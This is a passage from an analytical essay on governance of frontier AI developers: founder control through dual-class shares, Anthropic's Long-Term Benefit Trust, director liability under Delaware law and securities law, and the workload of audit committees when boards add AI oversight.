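Delaware could require its corporations to have a safety committee, but they could avoid the requirement by reincorporating in another state. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. Reincorporating doesn't require moving offices or staff. It usually needs shareholders' approval, which is easy to get when founders control the votes. Companies couldn't avoid a federal law this way, because it would apply in every state.

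Leaving the stock exchange is much harder for a company of Anthropic's size, since someone would have to buy out its public shareholders or leave them with shares that are hard to sell. A private developer can more easily delay listing. Exame reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in private funding in 2026. But in December OpenAI was still struggling to complete its latest round, even after cutting the target from $30 billion to $20 billion. Anthropic raised four times that amount in its public offering. A developer that needs this much money is unlikely to stay private to avoid paying a few more directors, although it might if the committee could block its most profitable models.

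A listed group could also move its AI laboratory into a separate private company and buy the models from it. This would defeat a rule based on listing but not one based on compute, which would still cover the laboratory. If the new law had higher tiers based on revenue or spending, the group might argue that the laboratory was no longer an affiliate. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate covers control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns its AI unit directly. A court might well reject such an odd reading, but Congress could fix the wording in one sentence.

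The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that operates in US interstate or foreign commerce, wherever it is based. To avoid the law, a company that moved its headquarters abroad would also have to give up its American customers.

Foreign developers that publish their models for anyone to download are the hardest to reach. If DeepSeek ignored an American committee rule, the government could bar US cloud companies from hosting its models, but people could still run copies they had already downloaded. American developers could fairly complain that their Chinese competitors did not face the same rule. That complaint is weak if the rule costs them only a few directors' pay, but stronger if the committee delays their releases.

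## Independent directors in companies that founders control

Founders control most of the publicly traded American frontier developers. If a law required these companies to put independent directors on a safety committee, the founders could often choose those directors and replace any who opposed them.

### Dual-class shares and the controlled-company exemption

A company with dual-class shares has at least two kinds of share with different voting rights. Typically it sells one-vote shares to the public while its founders keep shares with ten votes each. At that ratio, a founder who owns all the ten-vote shares needs about 9.1% of the company's shares to have a majority of the votes. According to the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology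 companies, 15 out of 31 did (figures cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The NYSE and Nasdaq treat a listed company as a controlled company if one person, group or other company has more than half the votes for directors. They do not require a controlled company to have a majority of independent directors, an independent committee to set executives' pay, or an independent committee to nominate new directors. The usual justification is that a majority owner already has the power and the motive to watch the managers. This is less convincing for dual-class companies, where a founder with most of the votes may bear only a tenth of any loss.

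The exemption for controlled companies does not cover the audit committee. Under section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley, even a company whose founder has 90% of the votes must have a fully independent one. Congress did exempt controlled companies from the Dodd-Frank Act's requirement for independent pay committees.

A safety committee rule could therefore follow either of two precedents, the pay committee rule or section 301. SpaceX, Anthropic and Meta are all controlled companies, so they would be covered only if the rule were modelled on section 301. Even then, a drafter could exempt them by accident, for instance by leaving the details to the exchanges' governance rules with their usual exemptions. The safest course is to state in the law that controlled companies must comply.

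### Who elects the directors at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the board. Musk chooses those directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. All shareholders elect the remaining directors together, and he controls that vote too while he holds a majority of all votes. He could therefore sell enough shares to lose his overall majority and still choose most of the board. The May filing left his percentage blank because SpaceX had not yet set the size and price of its offering. But SpaceX expected him to control the outcome of any shareholder vote, and it planned to use the exemptions for controlled companies.

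In recent years, Mark Zuckerberg has held about 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its shares, because nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each. He can elect or remove the whole board. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half the votes. Neither has a majority alone, so to change the board, one would need the support of the other or of a large block of outside shareholders.

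### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust, each of which holds one special share. The founders' share, Class F, belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues. The trust's share, Class T, lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. This trust is called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The founders use their share to choose the remaining directors.

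The seven founders control the Class F share jointly. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, each has one vote on how to use it and a majority normally decides. If they cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders. Each founder also has more than 240 million Class A shares before the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a second Financial Express article of the same title puts each founder's own holding at 1.6% of all votes afterwards. If all seven agree, they have about 61% of the general vote, much the same as Zuckerberg has at Meta, but they cannot use it to remove the trust's directors.

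The founders can give away nearly all their shares without losing the Class F votes. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Under Delaware law, shareholders can normally remove directors from such a board only for cause, which would make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace a safety committee.

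| Company | Who has a majority of the general vote | Who can remove a safety committee member from the board |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk | Musk |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Anthropic | Seven founders together | The trust, if it elected the member; otherwise the founders |

The trust appears to have elected both members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, before the offering, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the LessWrong user loops (2026). The founders therefore could not have voted either of them off the board.

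Removing a director from a committee is easier than removing one from the board, because the board decides who serves on its committees. Nominating committees often recommend those assignments. Anthropic has a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit and pay committees, but it used the controlled-company exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is also a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. A law requiring safety committees could deal with this by letting only the independent directors appoint or remove those committees' members.

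### Whether a director can oppose the person who chose them

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argue in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017) that the usual system gives independent directors the wrong incentives. A formally independent director still needs the controller's support to stay on the board, and has little to gain by protecting anyone else. The controller rarely has to threaten directors, because they can choose agreeable people in the first place. Wintoki and Xi found that companies replaced insiders with friendly outsiders after 2002, which suggests that this is easy to do.

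Defenders of the system reply that directors also care about their reputations and about lawsuits. Someone with a successful career elsewhere, such as Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, has little need for a seat at Anthropic. Directors can resign in public. A listed US company must disclose the circumstances if a director resigns over a disagreement about how it operates and its executives know that. A founder who forces out a respected safety expert could then face awkward questions from customers, regulators and staff.

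These pressures probably work well against gross misconduct, which is likely to come out eventually. They work less well for judgment calls, which would make up most of a safety committee's hard decisions. Suppose the testers want another month with a new model, the founder wants to release it now, and the evidence is unclear. A director who sides with the testers is immediately in dispute with the founder. Giving way carries little risk, because nobody outside the company will learn that there was a choice, and even if the model later causes harm, the director can say that reasonable people disagreed.

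Bebchuk and Hamdani propose giving public investors, meaning the shareholders other than the controller, a say in electing or keeping some of the independent directors, so that the controller could no longer choose and dismiss them alone. These directors would have a special role where the controller's interests conflict with other shareholders'. The UK has a mild version of this for listed companies with a controlling shareholder. Their independent directors need the support of a majority of the other shareholders as well as a majority of all shareholders. But if a candidate doesn't win over the other shareholders, the company can wait 90 days and hold a second vote that requires only a majority of all shareholders, including the controller.

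### Who should choose directors for the public

Giving other shareholders a vote makes sense when a controller takes money from them, for instance by having the company overpay for another business the controller owns. It is much less suited to AI safety, because the founder and the other shareholders can both gain from releasing a profitable but dangerous model. Public investors might use their vote to replace a cautious director with one who would approve releases faster.

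The most obvious alternative is to let a regulator appoint a safety director. This represents the public most clearly but also puts a government representative inside the company, and governments want things other than safety from AI developers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use shows how an administration might be tempted to use the seat. Employees are another possibility. They know far more about the models than outside investors do, and some would be hard to fool. But many own shares, and most of OpenAI's staff backed the chief executive against the board in 2023.

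Letting a regulator veto safety committee members would be less intrusive than letting it appoint them. US bank regulators can already reject new directors at troubled banks. An AI regulator could similarly reject committee members who lacked expertise or were too close to the founder, while shareholders kept the right to elect the board. The law could also give members fixed terms and let the company remove them early only for misconduct or incapacity, with an explanation to the regulator. A founder could still pick people likely to agree, but couldn't remove them for changing their minds. These rules would suit SpaceX and Meta, where the founder can outvote all other shareholders, without requiring them to adopt Anthropic's governance structure.

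### The case for founder control

Founder control can also make a company safer. Suppose a developer delays a model for three months to fix a fault that outsiders can't see, and its revenue falls behind a competitor's. At an ordinary listed company, impatient investors could nominate and elect new directors. At Anthropic, public shareholders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", as the company warns in the registration statement that Lichtenberg quotes. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company also warns that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, which is an advantage for someone worried about AI safety.

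But the same votes protect a founder who refuses to spend money on safety. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who raised the issue at annual meetings. Because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, Meta could safely ignore them. Founder control makes a company follow its founders' priorities more closely, and those priorities may change as the founders age, fall out or face new competitors.

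Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some protection even without the founders' votes. Delaware law requires the directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty helps them justify a costly delay but does much less to force one, because only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce it. A hospital harmed by one of the company's models could not use this duty to sue.

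### Testing the case on the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's structure is meant to provide the benefits of founder control without relying entirely on the founders. The founders' shares protect the company from investors, while a trust is supposed to protect the mission from everyone with a financial stake. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees whose power would grow over time until they could select a majority of the board. If the founders wanted to release a model and a safety committee made up of directors elected by the trust objected, the founders could not vote those directors out.

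The trustees act only through the directors they choose. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), and they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit). Directors do not have to meet the trustees' standard of financial disinterest. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director and another of the trust's choices, had 9,410 restricted stock units in Anthropic, which would be worth about $700,000 at $74 a share, the midpoint of the price range in *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026). Such pay is normal for a director, but it gives him a stake in the company's commercial success.

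The trust also failed to use all its power. Before the offering, it could fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. One of those four became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty on 7 October. The trust therefore had no majority, because the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. Any law that gives an outside body seats on a board should set a deadline for filling them.

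The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This protects them from the founders and investors, but it leaves no obvious way to replace them if they neglect their job. The four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. That might be enough if the trustees chose directors who knew AI safety, since the directors oversee the company.

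The most serious doubt about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is whether shareholders can overrule it. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), its designers planned to let a supermajority of shareholders do so, with a threshold that would rise as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune reported on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but still cited investors' power to terminate the trust as a concern. By October, loops could find no such power in the company's charter and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

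The stock market listing seems to have changed who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. Employees have their own Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters. If he is right, the trust is secure against outside investors but not against the people who build the models. Requiring founders and employees to agree is still a substantial safeguard, particularly if many employees joined the company because they cared about safety. That safeguard would be weakest in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023.

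## What directors personally risk when oversight fails

Delisting punishes the company, but shareholders and the SEC can also sue a director who gave way to a founder if the result is a disaster. Outside directors seldom pay any of their own money in these cases, and people injured by a product can't bring them.

### Who can sue and what they must prove

Under Delaware law, directors have a duty to oversee the company. A shareholder enforces this duty through a derivative suit, a claim made for the company, so any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholder must show that too few directors could judge the claim impartially, for instance because they would be deciding whether to sue themselves.

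Investors can also sue under federal securities law. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers errors in the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares or bonds to the public. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act covers false statements on which investors relied in later trading. The SEC can bring its own cases without showing that anyone lost money.

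| Claim | Who brings it | What decides whether an outside director is liable | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight duty | A shareholder, for the company | Bad faith, such as knowingly neglecting the job | Insurers |
| Section 11 | Investors who bought the securities on offer | Whether the director can prove reasonable care | The company or its insurers |
| Section 10(b) | Investors who traded | Knowledge of the falsehood, or extreme recklessness | The company or its insurers |
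| SEC enforcement | The SEC | The charge; cases usually involve ignored warnings | The director, if there is a fine |

Investors' lawsuits reflect these standards. From 2000 to 2003, investors named outside directors in half of section 11 cases but only 13% of section 10(b) cases (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, *Outside Director Liability*, 2006).

Under Section 11, directors can defend themselves against liability for an error in the audited accounts by showing that they believed the accounts and had no reason not to. For most of the rest of the registration statement, they must also show that they made a reasonable investigation. This stricter standard applies to a developer's description of its own safety tests unless an outside expert has formally vouched for it. Anthropic's directors would therefore have more to prove if the registration statement for its November offering misdescribed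 its safety tests than if it misstated audited revenue.

Precise safety claims also carry more legal risk than vague ones. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds over its statements about cybersecurity. The court dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue claims over specific statements on the company's website about passwords and access controls, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). The SEC later dropped the remaining claims, but a cautious lawyer could still advise a developer to make its published safety framework vaguer.

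### From Caremark to Boeing

Lawyers call oversight suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Directors must set up a system for reporting problems and monitor it, and an utter failure to do so can amount to bad faith, according to Midpage's summary of *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019). In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors are liable only if they set up no system or consciously ignored the one they had. The directors in that case won. Their bank had failed to report suspicious transactions, but it had a reasonable reporting system.

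Plaintiffs still have to show that directors "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" (quoted in Goodwin, *The Caremark Chimera*, 2019). For years almost any compliance programme was enough to defeat a claim, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made that less certain.

Blue Bell Creameries, a large ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people and shut down all its plants. Its board had no food safety committee and no routine for receiving food safety reports. The board minutes contained no record that tests had repeatedly found listeria. When a shareholder sued, the directors replied that the company had sanitation manuals, outside testing and government inspections. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because it thought the shareholder was complaining about how well the system worked, not about whether one existed.

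The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. A board must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up monitoring at board level, as Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) quotes the court. Complying with food regulations didn't show that the directors themselves were monitoring food safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). By the same reasoning, publishing the safety framework California requires doesn't show that a developer's board oversees safety. The duty also applies to private developers such as OpenAI, since Blue Bell was private.

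The court took a broader view of independence than section 301 does. It doubted that one retired executive could impartially judge a claim against Blue Bell's chief executive, because the retiree owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also helped get a college building named after him. The SEC's fee test would miss a tie like this.

The Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing in September 2021, after two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) describes two alleged failures: the board had no means of overseeing aircraft safety before the first crash, in October 2018, and it ignored warning signs between that crash and the second, in March 2019. The court let the suit proceed, and the directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra's *Boeing’s Board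 Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

Courts had moved from asking whether a company had a compliance system to asking whether its directors monitored the risk most likely to kill its customers. But both rulings only allowed a suit to continue on the facts alleged, and neither found a director liable. The Boeing court called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win a judgment, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021).

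Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor a danger that no law addresses, which could make it difficult to sue the directors of AI developers. The *Marchand* court treated food safety as a compliance issue, and in 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight suit against SolarWinds' directors partly because the company had not broken any law. An AI safety suit would therefore be strongest where a developer had violated a statute such as SB 53. Even a modest disclosure law could strengthen the directors' duty by creating legal requirements for them to oversee.

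### How a committee protects and exposes its members

A safety committee is good evidence that the board tried to oversee safety. Paul, Weiss' *Board Oversight of "Mission-Critical" Regulatory Issues* (2021) draws this lesson from Boeing and suggests that boards assign the central risk to a committee in that committee's charter. If the committee meets regularly, receives reports and asks questions, a shareholder will struggle to prove bad faith, even if the members misjudge the danger.

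But a committee also means that warnings go to specific directors. Suppose testers tell a safety committee in writing that a new model can break into outside systems, and the members do nothing. They can no longer say they didn't know, though directors outside the committee may be able to. Members who discuss a warning and decide to accept the risk face much less personal risk, because the law punishes conscious neglect but seldom punishes a bad decision.

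Under SEC rules adopted in 2003, naming a director as the audit committee's financial expert does not increase that person's duties or liability, or make him or her an "expert" under section 11. Without this protection, the most qualified member would have had the most reason to refuse the title. An AI law that required safety experts on the committee should give them the same protection, but it shouldn't excuse an expert who recognizes a serious warning and ignores it.

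### How rarely outside directors pay

Black and colleagues searched for every case from 1980 to 2005 in which an outside director of a public company personally paid damages or legal costs. They surveyed law firms, insurers, brokers and regulators because settlements often don't show who paid. They found 13, ten of which involved oversight failures. By comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities cases between 1991 and 2004 alone. The researchers excluded insider trading cases and may have missed a few older payments.

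Several layers of protection explain the low number:

- **Charter exculpation.** Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. The state introduced this after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the only trial in the study after which outside directors paid personally.
- **Indemnification.** A solvent company can pay a director's legal costs, and damages in investors' suits, if the director acted in good faith. It can't pay damages in a derivative suit, because the money would simply come back to it.
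- **Insurance.** Directors' and officers' insurance can cover what the company can't pay. Legal costs usually count towards the policy limit, so plaintiffs who fight on reduce the money available to them and have good reason to settle early.

*Stone v. Ritter* made oversight failure a breach of loyalty, so a company's charter can't shield directors from liability for it. A director who lost a case like Boeing's at trial would depend heavily on insurance, which is one reason such cases tend to settle.

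These protections failed at WorldCom and Enron. Both companies were bankrupt, their insurance covered only a small part of the claims, and some of their directors were rich. WorldCom's investors had a section 11 claim for $11 billion. Its insurers disputed the policy and eventually paid $35 million. In 2005, twelve outside directors agreed to pay $24.75 million themselves, and most of them reportedly gave up about a fifth of their wealth, not counting homes and retirement accounts. Ten Enron directors paid $13 million, a tenth of what directors had made by selling Enron shares while the price was inflated, and another $1.5 million in a case over employees' pensions.

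The section 10(b) claims against both groups had already failed for lack of evidence that they knew of the fraud, but they could still be held liable under section 11's negligence standard. Investigators found no sign that the members of WorldCom's audit committee knew about the false accounts, but they found the committee so passive that it was unlikely to detect anything but a blatant fraud.

Audit committee members have paid in less famous cases too. Two at Ramtek, a computer graphics company with no directors' insurance, paid $300,000 between them plus legal fees. Black and colleagues think a well-insured company should be able to prevent most such cases. Their data end in 2005, but the conditions they identified as leading to personal payments are still rare. If an accident bankrupted Anthropic soon after its share offering, most of those conditions could apply to its directors.

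### SEC cases against audit committee members

Black and colleagues found no case through 2005 in which the SEC had fined an outside director for poor oversight, and only one in which it had banned a director from public company boards for it. The SEC has since brought more cases, mostly against directors who ignored specific warnings.

| Year | Company | The SEC's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | InfoGroup | The audit committee chair failed to act on warning signs while the chief executive took about $9.5 million for personal expenses |
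| 2011 | DHB Industries | Three audit committee members were wilfully blind to signs of fraud |
| 2014 | Two companies | Both audit committee chairs failed to act on "massive red flags" |
| 2024 | Kubient | The audit committee chair did nothing after an employee's warning about revenue |

The accounts of these cases come from law firms, including Cooley's *SEC Charges Director With Primary Securities Law Violations* on InfoGroup, Gibson Dunn's account of DHB, and Debevoise's *SEC Focuses on “Gatekeepers” in Recent Enforcement Actions* (2014). None suggests that an audit committee must check every figure. Ropes & Gray's *A Cautionary Tale for Audit Committee Chairs* (2010) calls that reading of the InfoGroup case an overreaction, because the chair knew of the warning signs.

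Kubient sold a tool for detecting advertising fraud. When it went public, one deal supplied more than 90% of its revenue, and the SEC alleged that the chief executive had others fabricate reports to support that revenue (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Key Takeaways from SEC Fraud Charges*, 2024). The SEC charged the finance chief and the audit committee chair over their inaction. In July 2026 a court entered a final judgment against the finance chief, who agreed, without admitting the allegations, to a $30,000 fine and a three-year ban from running or directing public companies (SEC, *Joshua A. Weiss*, 2026).

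The SEC files such a case against an independent director once every few years at most, according to Walker Newell, a former SEC enforcement official. These cases may become rarer, since SEC actions against public companies fell by about 30% in fiscal 2025, according to Cornerstone Research figures in Securities Docket's *SEC Dismisses SolarWinds Case with Prejudice*.

Even a small fine can hurt, because the SEC has generally insisted that the director pay it personally. In 2024 the SEC penalized a director for not disclosing a friendship, though the legal tests of independence largely ignore friendships. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Fines Director for Failing to Disclose Friendship With Exec*, he paid $175,000 and accepted a five-year ban after standing for election as independent without disclosing his close friendship with an executive. The offence was hiding the friendship,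 so the case poses little risk to a company that openly appoints the founder's friends.

### The changes in Delaware and Texas

A company's state of incorporation determines how easily shareholders can enforce directors' oversight duty. Delaware law governs Anthropic and OpenAI and has long governed Alphabet and Meta, while Texas law governs SpaceX. In 2025, both states made it harder to sue directors.

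Before filing suit, shareholders can demand certain company records. The Blue Bell shareholder built his case this way, according to *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). Since Delaware changed its law in March 2025, shareholders have mostly been limited to formal documents, such as minutes and papers given to the board. Emails in which engineers warn executives will be harder to get, but shareholders will still be able to see if the minutes never mention safety.

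Texas went further in May 2025 by requiring shareholders who sue a listed company's directors for breach of duty to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A board that never thought about safety might therefore escape liability. Texas also lets listed companies require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit, which could mean $30 billion of shares at a company worth $1 trillion.

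Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors have a duty to weigh the public interest. Shareholders of a listed company can sue to enforce that duty only if they own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many funds can meet that requirement at Anthropic. OpenAI has no listed shares, so its shareholders need 2% of the company, which few have apart from its non-profit parent and largest investors. Winning a suit against either company's directors would be difficult, because Delaware law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person would have approved it.

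### Whether safety directors should face more liability

All these suits protect the public only weakly. Damages in an oversight case depend on what the company lost, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that the company had to pay for it. Letting shareholders bring more claims against directors wouldn't change that. A regulator who could fine or ban directors for ignoring safety warnings would be more useful, since the penalty wouldn't depend on the company's losses.

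One objection is that good candidates would refuse to serve. Black and colleagues report that fear of liability was already a leading reason for turning down board seats, even though the risk was tiny. In a companion article, they defend near-zero personal liability, provided that reputation and other pressures give directors enough reason to be vigilant. After 2002, many large companies quickly recruited financial experts to their audit committees, which suggests that the deterrent effect is manageable. But AI safety experts are much scarcer than accountants, and those with the most to lose might be the first to decline.

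Defensive paperwork is a bigger worry. In the Boeing case, the court inferred that if the company's records lacked helpful evidence, none existed, according to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021). Lawyers therefore tell boards to document their oversight. This can help, since a committee that must record its questions has to ask some, but it also encourages boards to write minutes for a judge. Staff may also stop giving candid warnings. Industry leaders feared that the SolarWinds case would "weaponize" honest risk assessments and discourage security officers from writing problems down, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. An AI tester who expects a report to become evidence might soften it, and the committee would lose the information it most needs.

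A narrow rule would avoid much of this. The law could penalize directors who receive a written warning of serious danger and fail to investigate it, but not those who investigate and reach the wrong conclusion. It could cap the fine at a year or two of director's pay and forbid the company or its insurers to cover it. A ban from serving on other boards would worry a wealthy director more than a fine. To keep reports candid, the law could give the regulator full access to them but limit their use in private suits. It could also penalize managers who discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

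## The workload of audit committees and where boards put new risks

Penalizing directors for ignoring written warnings makes sense only if they have time to read them. Audit committees now oversee much more than the accounts and the auditor, and many boards have recently made them responsible for overseeing artificial intelligence as well. A board that has to oversee dangerous AI models could assign the work to its audit committee, a risk committee or a separate safety committee, or keep it with the full board.

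### What boards have added since 2002

Section 301 covered the auditor, complaints about accounting, and the committee's advisers and funding. The NYSE's 2003 rules went further, requiring audit committees to help the board oversee legal compliance and to discuss the company's policies for assessing and managing risk. After that, the audit committee was the natural place for boards to put a new risk. *The Audit Committee's Expanding Role* (Herbold, 2025) describes the committee's newer duties as ones that "don't fit neatly into another committee's charter".

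Cybersecurity is the clearest case of boards giving a new risk to the audit committee. The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing that their audit committee oversaw it rose from 39% in 2020 to 64% in 2025. In the S&P SmallCap index, the share rose from 18% to 53%. *Audit Committee Oversight* (Morrison, 2025) takes these figures from a yearly count by the data firm Ideagen and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. Some of the increase may come from companies disclosing duties that their committees already had.

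The Center for Audit Quality also runs a yearly survey with Deloitte, which audits companies and advises their boards. Both have an interest in presenting audit committees as important and in need of help. Their *Audit Committee Practices Report* (2025) is based on an autumn 2024 survey that asked 237 people, mostly from the boards of large US public companies, who had primary oversight of several risks.

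| Risk | Audit committee | Full board | Risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 62% | 23% | Not given for all companies |
| Company-wide risk management | 52% | 28% | 19% |
| AI | 20% | 58% | 10% |

The audit committee also ranked legal compliance and sustainability reporting among its priorities. At non-financial companies, 63% of respondents said the audit committee oversaw company-wide risk management. At financial companies only 21% did, because many of them have a risk committee.

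The average quarterly meeting lasted two hours and 28 minutes, or about ten hours over a year. If a meeting covered ten subjects equally, each would get about 15 minutes, roughly as long as Enron's committee spent on a year's LJM deals. Only 12% of respondents said they lacked time for their agenda. Respondents were also overwhelmingly satisfied with how their committees handled disputes between management and the auditor, but auditors interviewed in 2006 were less positive. Directors' satisfaction with their own meetings is therefore weak evidence that they have enough time.

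### Where boards have put AI

Few companies used to tell shareholders who oversaw AI. ISS-Corporate's *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2024) found that about 15% of the S&P 500 did so in documents filed between September 2022 and September 2023, even counting companies that only named a director with AI expertise. ISS-Corporate sells governance advice to companies, so it benefits when investors expect more disclosure.

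Glass Lewis, which sells voting advice to investors, reviewed the S&P 100's 2025 proxy statements and found that 54% of the companies disclosed board oversight of AI. Of those, 63% assigned it to a committee, most often the audit or technology committee (*US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). So about a third of the S&P 100 had named a committee, a fifth had kept AI with the full board, and the rest disclosed no board oversight of it.

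The audit firm EY tracks board committees across the whole S&P 500, and it sells audits and advice to the companies it counts. *Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways* (Morrison, 2025) reports that the number of companies naming a committee for AI more than tripled in 2025, and that they most commonly chose the audit committee. According to *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), most companies had widened the work of an existing committee, usually audit, to cover technology such as AI and cybersecurity, and only 17% had a technology committee in 2026. EY's two reports give inconsistent figures for earlier years, with technology committees at 13% in 2025 in the first and 15% in 2022 in the second. The growth is probably real, but its pace is uncertain.

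In another count, the law firm Latham & Watkins found that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards had assigned oversight of AI to a specific committee (*Recent Developments for Directors*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

Audit committees have been slow to learn how to oversee AI. In 2026, 82% of the nearly 250 audit committee members who answered a Deloitte survey called their oversight of AI governance emerging or limited, and 70% named technology as the skill their committee most needed (Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*). Auditors seem to agree, since 57% of audit partners in a Center for Audit Quality survey put AI governance among audit committees' biggest challenges, compared with 51% for cybersecurity (Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI*, 2026).

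Assigning responsibility for AI can also change very little. IBM, which sells AI products, surveyed more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East, according to IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026). Nearly all said their company had formally assigned AI risk at board level, and 26% said it had a dedicated board committee. Eight in ten said an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, but only 40% of those companies had changed an AI governance policy in response. Some incidents would not have called for a policy change, but most of them probably did.

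### Whether extra duties weaken financial oversight

The most direct evidence comes from audit committees' charters, the documents in which boards set out the committees' duties. In *Are Audit Committees Overloaded?*, Ashraf, Choudhary and Jaggi (2024) used charters to measure how much each company emphasized its audit committee's oversight of financial risk management, which they consider outside the committee's core work. Companies that emphasized it more had less reliable accounts, as measured by restatements. The relationship was weaker where the committee had more directors to share the work.

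In an earlier draft, additional duties related to financial reporting were associated with more reliable accounts and unrelated duties with less reliable ones, which suggests that the kind of duty matters more than the number. A committee may handle a long agenda well if learning about one subject helps its members understand the others. Directors who study how a company records revenue will understand its controls better, but they will learn little about either by studying whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon.

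The extra duties may not have caused the restatements, because a company with complicated finances has more reason to ask its audit committee to watch financial risk and more opportunities to get its accounts wrong. The relationship is weaker at larger committees, which favours the overload explanation because complicated finances alone would not obviously produce that difference. But charters show what a committee is supposed to do, and some duties may take hardly any of its time.

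Work for other companies can also overload directors. Tanyi and Smith found that companies whose audit committee chairs or financial experts were busy with similar positions elsewhere had higher abnormal accruals and were more likely to meet or just beat earnings benchmarks, a common sign that managers have adjusted the figures. They found no such effect for the committee's other members. Ghafran, O'Sullivan and Yasmin, in *When does audit committee busyness influence earnings management in the UK?*, found lower earnings quality at FTSE 350 companies with busier committee members between 2007 and 2013.

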